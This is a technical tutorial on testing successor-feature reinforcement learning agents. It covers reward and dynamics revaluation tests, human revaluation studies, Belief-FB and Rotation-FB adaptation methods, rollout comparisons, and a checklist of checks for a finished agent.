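An agent's knowledge may depend on the reward even if the agent stores predictions and reward weights in different places. For example, its predictions may give correct values only for the reward weights used in training. A tester can check for this with a revaluation test, which changes only the reward or only the dynamics and measures whether the agent's behaviour adapts without relearning.

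### Changing only the reward

Suppose the agent in the two-hall world has learned to go left and then right with reward weights of (1, 1). In hall A, its successor features are (2, 1.5) for left and (0, 2.5) for right, so left is worth 3.5 and right is worth 2.5. Coffee then becomes worthless, but the tester lets the agent discover this only in hall B. The agent goes left there once, collects a coffee and receives a reward of 0 instead of 1. If the learning rate for the weights is 1, coffee's weight drops to 0. Back in hall A, left is now worth 1.5 and right is still worth 2.5, so the agent goes right, although it hasn't tried either move there since the change.

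From the same trip, an agent with an ordinary value function learns that going left in hall B is worth 0. Its entries for hall A are still 3.5 and 2.5, so it goes left and earns 1.5.

With a larger agent, the tester should state the new weights at first, so that mistakes in inferring them don't affect the result. The tester should also stop all updates to ψ, because otherwise the agent may do well by relearning. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid, and the goal moved to another corner every 100 episodes. With successor features, episodes lasted 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned values directly. But the agent with successor features kept updating ψ, and after each move it went back to acting at random for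 a while. In another run, the researchers kept the share of random actions at 30% and moved the goal every 400 episodes. The agent learned to reach the first goal, then hit the 200-step limit when the goal moved. It did well again only when a goal like the first one came back. The good result in the first run therefore depended on relearning ψ with plenty of exploration.

### Changing only the dynamics

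Suppose coffees and parcels are both worth 1 again, but going left from hall A leads straight to the exit. The agent still collects two coffees on the way out, so the true return for going left is 2. Its stored features for left have not changed from (2, 1.5), so it values left at 3.5. Going right would earn 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The agent therefore goes left and earns 0.5 less than it would have by going right.

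The agent cannot detect this from the reward weights, because two coffees still earn 2 and it predicts the reward for each step perfectly. The error appears only when the agent updates ψ. With a learning rate of 1, one trip to the left changes the entry to (2, 0), and the agent goes right on the next run.

It recovers this quickly because the change is right next to the choice. In a row of fifty halls, the effect of a change in the last hall would spread back one hall per run, as slowly as the effect of a new reward does in an ordinary value function. Like the reward test, a strict test of changed dynamics therefore lets the agent experience the new transition only when it starts nearby, then has it choose from the original starting point.

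Benchmarks for zero-shot reinforcement learning usually don't test changes in dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* defines the problem as a family of tasks that share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. A model can therefore score highly on such tasks and still fail when the dynamics change, for example when a door is closed.

### How rewards shape the stored predictions

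Even with fixed dynamics, successor features are only partly separate from reward, because they describe a policy and some reward usually shaped that policy. If only coffee matters, the agent goes left twice, and the successor features for its first move are (2.5, 0). If coffees and parcels both matter, it goes left and then right, and the features for the same first move are (2, 1.5), even though the building hasn't changed. *Advantages and Limitations* makes the same point with two small worlds that differ only in the reward for two moves, and concludes that successor features learned for one optimal policy can only be a starting point for learning another.

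This can make an agent fail a reward test even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The first has two cupboards, worth 2 and 1, and the agent may open only one. The second has a single cupboard worth 3. Each cupboard has its own feature, and there is no discounting. The trained agent goes to the second room. If it entered the first room, it would open the cupboard worth 2.

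The other cupboard in the first room then rises in value from 1 to 10. The agent's prediction for entering that room contains no visits to this cupboard, so the new weight is multiplied by zero. The first room still seems to be worth 2, and the agent goes to the second room, which seems to be worth 3. A test that started inside the first room would miss this problem, because the agent has a separate prediction for each action there and would open the cupboard worth 10 at once.

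An agent with several stored policies may avoid this mistake, since generalized policy improvement (GPI) performs at least as well as the best of them when the predictions are accurate. But the agent usually learned those policies from rewards too. *A Unified Framework* distinguishes reward-free training, such as learning the successor representation of a fixed policy, from pseudo reward-free training, in which the agent practises on random rewards that carry no information about later tasks. The choice of practice rewards still matters, as Bendib and colleagues found when they drew task vectors from recorded behaviour.

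Features can also carry traces of past rewards. For instance, a network trained when coffees and parcels had equal prices may have merged them into one feature. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting the features of the next state, so they don't depend on a policy. Training needs an extra penalty to prevent representation collapse, but the results are competitive with more complicated methods. Learning features this way removes one source of reward traces, but the successor features the model builds on them still belong to particular policies.

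### Between model-free and model-based learning

Model-free learning stores the values of a policy, while model-based learning can predict the rewards of any sequence of actions. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) compares two ways of compressing states to examine how successor features relate to both kinds of learning. A value-predictive representation keeps enough information to predict the values of one policy, while a reward-predictive representation keeps enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions, so it doesn't depend on a policy.

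In the small world of Yau and colleagues' counterexample, the two middle states are both worth 2 under the best policy, so a representation that only has to predict state values could merge them. But going up earns 2 in one and 1 in the other, and nobody could tell from the merged state which reward to expect.

Lehnert and Littman's example is a 3 × 3 grid with a reward for entering the right-hand column. An agent that tracks only its column can still predict every reward, and it has three states to learn about instead of nine. If the reward moves to the left-hand column, or a fault swaps the effects of "left" and "right" everywhere, the three columns remain a good description. The agent has to learn the new dynamics, but only for three states. A wall in front of a single cell would make that cell behave differently from the rest of its column, so the three columns would no longer be a good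 description.

Ordinary successor features are closer to model-free learning, since the agent learns them by temporal differences for one policy. Lehnert and Littman's variant, the linear successor feature model, learns a reward-predictive representation instead. In their simulations, agents that reused such a representation in a new task needed less data than agents that learned about each state separately. The grouping of states can carry over even when both dynamics and rewards change, but the agent has to learn the predictions again.

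A complete successor representation is closer to a model than it looks. Let Ψ be the table of expected discounted visits under a policy, P the table of one-step probabilities under the same policy, and I the identity matrix. Then

Ψ = I + γPΨ, so P = (I − Ψ⁻¹) / γ

In the two-hall world, the rows of Ψ are (1, 0.5) for hall A and (0, 1) for hall B. The formula gives (0, 1) and (0, 0) for the rows of P, so hall A leads to hall B and hall B leads out. An engineer who knows that the agent's move from hall A now leads to the exit can replace the first row of P with (0, 0) and recalculate Ψ without any new experience from the agent. A similar formula covers each action separately.

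The engineer can't do this with (2, 1.5), because many different routes could produce the same totals. A short list of named features is easier to read than a full table of visits, but harder to repair after a change in the dynamics. Inverting the table is practical only if the table is small and accurate.

### Revaluation tests on people

The revaluation test is best known from a 2017 study of people by Momennejad, Russek and colleagues. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 games. In each game, they learned two sequences of three images, each leading to a reward, and stated which starting image they preferred. They then saw only the later images, after the researchers had swapped either the two rewards or the links between the second and third images. Finally, they rated the starting images again. Either swap reverses which starting image is better, so a planner with a one-step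 model should handle both equally well, and a learner that stores only values should fail at both. Participants changed their preferences more after a reward swap than after a link swap (p < 0.01), as the successor representation predicts, but they adapted somewhat to both. In the second experiment, participants chose their own route through the rooms of a castle. More of them switched to the better first move after a change in rewards than after a change in the available routes (p = 0.0034). A third condition, policy revaluation, resembled the cupboard example, and participants found it about as hard as the changed routes. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with step-by-step planning.

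Policy revaluation mattered to this argument because it ruled out a simpler explanation, that people plan with a model but learn about rewards faster than about routes. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) reopen the question in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They tested 520 people with low-risk or high-risk drinking habits, including 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. These 130 did far better after reward changes than after route changes, where they switched no more often than when no switch was needed. But they handled policy revaluation as well as other reward changes.

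Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store predictions for a random policy. In the cupboard example, a random policy opens each cupboard in the first room half the time. After the change, an agent using these predictions values the room at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and goes there. The random policy does not depend on rewards, so its predictions are more reusable. They are also cruder, because a room with one excellent cupboard and one empty one may look worse than a room with two mediocre ones. Such a model fitted people's choices slightly better than a planner that learns faster about rewards, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data and could not rule out the planner.

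In their simulations, an agent with an ordinary successor representation showed the expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed in every revaluation condition, including the reward changes it should have handled. A tester should therefore run the test on a simulated agent of known design before drawing conclusions from another agent's failure.

### Adapting to changed dynamics

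Replay is one way to correct outdated predictions without walking the whole route again. The 2017 study mentions it as a possible explanation for how people adapted to changed routes. In the row of fifty halls, an agent that discovers a change in the last hall could update ψ there, then replay remembered steps from the earlier halls in reverse order to carry the correction back to the start. This works only if the memories are still valid, because replaying an old trip through a door that is now closed would restore the old prediction.

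Another approach is to train one model on many versions of the dynamics. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard forward-backward (FB) model does badly at this. The model can't tell which version a recording comes from, so it averages over their futures. Suppose half the recordings come from the original two-hall building and half from the one where left leads to the exit. For an agent that goes right in hall B, the averaged features for going left in hall A are (2, 0.75), worth 2.75 with reward weights of (1, 1). Going right is worth 2.5 in both buildings. The agent therefore goes left in both, which is wrong in the building where left leads to the exit.

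Their method, Belief-FB, adds a description of the current dynamics:

1. A transformer network takes a set of recorded steps, in any order and without rewards, and condenses them into a vector h. It learns to do this by using h to predict next states.
2. The forward network F receives h along with the task vector z. The backward network B doesn't, because performance dropped when it did.
3. In a new environment, the agent first acts at random for a short time. The transformer computes h from these steps, and the agent then follows the policy for the given reward.

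With h, the model can distinguish the two buildings. After one random trip to the left that ends at the exit, it can assign left a value of 2 and right a value of 2.5.

An extension, Rotation-FB, also changes how training draws the task vectors. The standard method draws them from all directions, so policies for different dynamics compete for the same region of the space. Rotation-FB draws them from a cone around h, which gives each version of the dynamics its own region. The table shows average scores on dynamics not used in training.

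| Environment | What varies | FB | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Walls and doorways | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Point-mass maze | Walls | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ant | Wind direction | 250 | 550 | 640 |
| Object manipulation | Friction | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Bobrin and colleagues also tried giving the model an exact label for each training environment. This version scored 0.90 on familiar layouts of the four rooms but only 0.10 on new ones, because a label learned for one layout is of no use in another. The vector h instead varies with the dynamics themselves. For the simulated ant, the vectors lay close to a circle, and their positions on it matched the wind direction, including the four directions the model had never trained on. A person could read the wind direction from a plot of these vectors, which is unusual for a learned representation.

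Adaptation was far from complete, though. Rotation-FB's score fell from 0.88 on familiar point-mass mazes to 0.55 on new ones, and from 740 to 640 for the ant. The agent must also explore each new environment before it can adapt, and recordings of that exploration gave poor results when they were shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration may not reveal enough in more complex environments, and that they tested only a narrow range of changes. The agent would also have to notice that the dynamics had changed before collecting a new recording.

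Humanoid robots pose the same problem on a larger scale, as Grigsby and colleagues' tests with varying wind and gravity showed. *BFM-Zero* (2025), a forward-backward model for humanoid control, uses its smooth space of task vectors for few-shot adaptation, which requires a little new experience.

### Comparing predictions with rollouts

A revaluation test can show that an agent fails to adapt, but not why. To check the predictions directly, the tester can compare them with rollouts, which are trial runs of the agent's policy. The tester places the agent in a chosen state, forces the first action, lets the agent follow its policy from there and adds up the discounted features. In the changed building, a rollout that starts by going left gives (2, 0), while the stored prediction is (2, 1.5), which includes parcels the agent will never collect.

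In random environments, the tester needs many rollouts. If a behaviour brings four coffees half the time and none otherwise, a single rollout always misses the average by two, and 100 rollouts reduce the standard error to 0.2. In tasks that never end, the tester must also cut each rollout short. With a discount of 0.9, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight.

The starting states should include unusual ones, which Lin and colleagues mostly left out when they checked their embedded self-prediction agents. If the rollouts are simulated, the simulator must use the current dynamics. A simulator of the original building would return (2, 1.5) and seem to confirm the stale prediction.

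### Altering a prediction

An agent may make accurate predictions without using them to choose its actions. The tester can check this by overwriting a prediction and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. At prices of (1, 1) in the original building, lowering the parcels predicted for left in hall A from 1.5 to 0 reduces left's value from 3.5 to 2. Right is worth 2.5, so the agent should now go right. If it still goes left, something else determines its choice, such as a separate value network.

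The change must be large enough to reverse the ranking. Lowering the parcels from 1.5 to 1 still gives going left a value of 3, so the agent should go left either way. With GPI, the tester must also change the entry for going left under every stored policy. If the agent has also stored "always left", going left is still worth 2.5 under that policy and ties with going right.

In a neural network, the tester should overwrite the prediction after the network has computed it. Changing the weights instead could alter many predictions at once, and might change the agent's choice in ways that don't depend on the prediction being tested. If the agent switches its choice after the overwrite, it uses the prediction. The tester still needs the rollouts to check whether the prediction is accurate.

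### Checks for a finished agent

Before any of these checks, the tester should confirm that the agent performs well on its original task. The reward and prediction checks below assume that ψ stays frozen.

| What to change or measure | What a pass looks like | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward and state the new weights | The agent does about as well as one retrained for the new reward | Features that can't express the reward, wrong predictions, or no suitable stored policy |
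| Change the reward and let the agent infer the weights | It predicts rewards accurately on steps it hasn't used for the fit | Missing features, or experience with too little variety |
| Raise the reward in a place the old policy avoids, then test from the usual start | The agent heads for that place | Predictions tied to the old policy |
| Change one transition, let the agent experience it only from nearby, then test from the usual start, with learning switched on | The agent changes its first move when it should | Stale successor features, the normal result without replay or a model |
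| Give the agent a short recording from an environment with new dynamics | It does nearly as well as in familiar environments | Futures averaged over different dynamics, or an uninformative recording |
| Train agents on different rewards and compare their predictions for the same features and policy | The predictions agree, apart from the usual variation between training runs | Traces of the training rewards in the predictions |
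| Compare stored predictions with rollouts under the current dynamics, including unusual states | The differences are within sampling error | Stale or poorly learned predictions |
| Overwrite a prediction by enough to reverse the ranking of two actions | The agent switches to the other action | A choice that depends on something other than the stored predictions |
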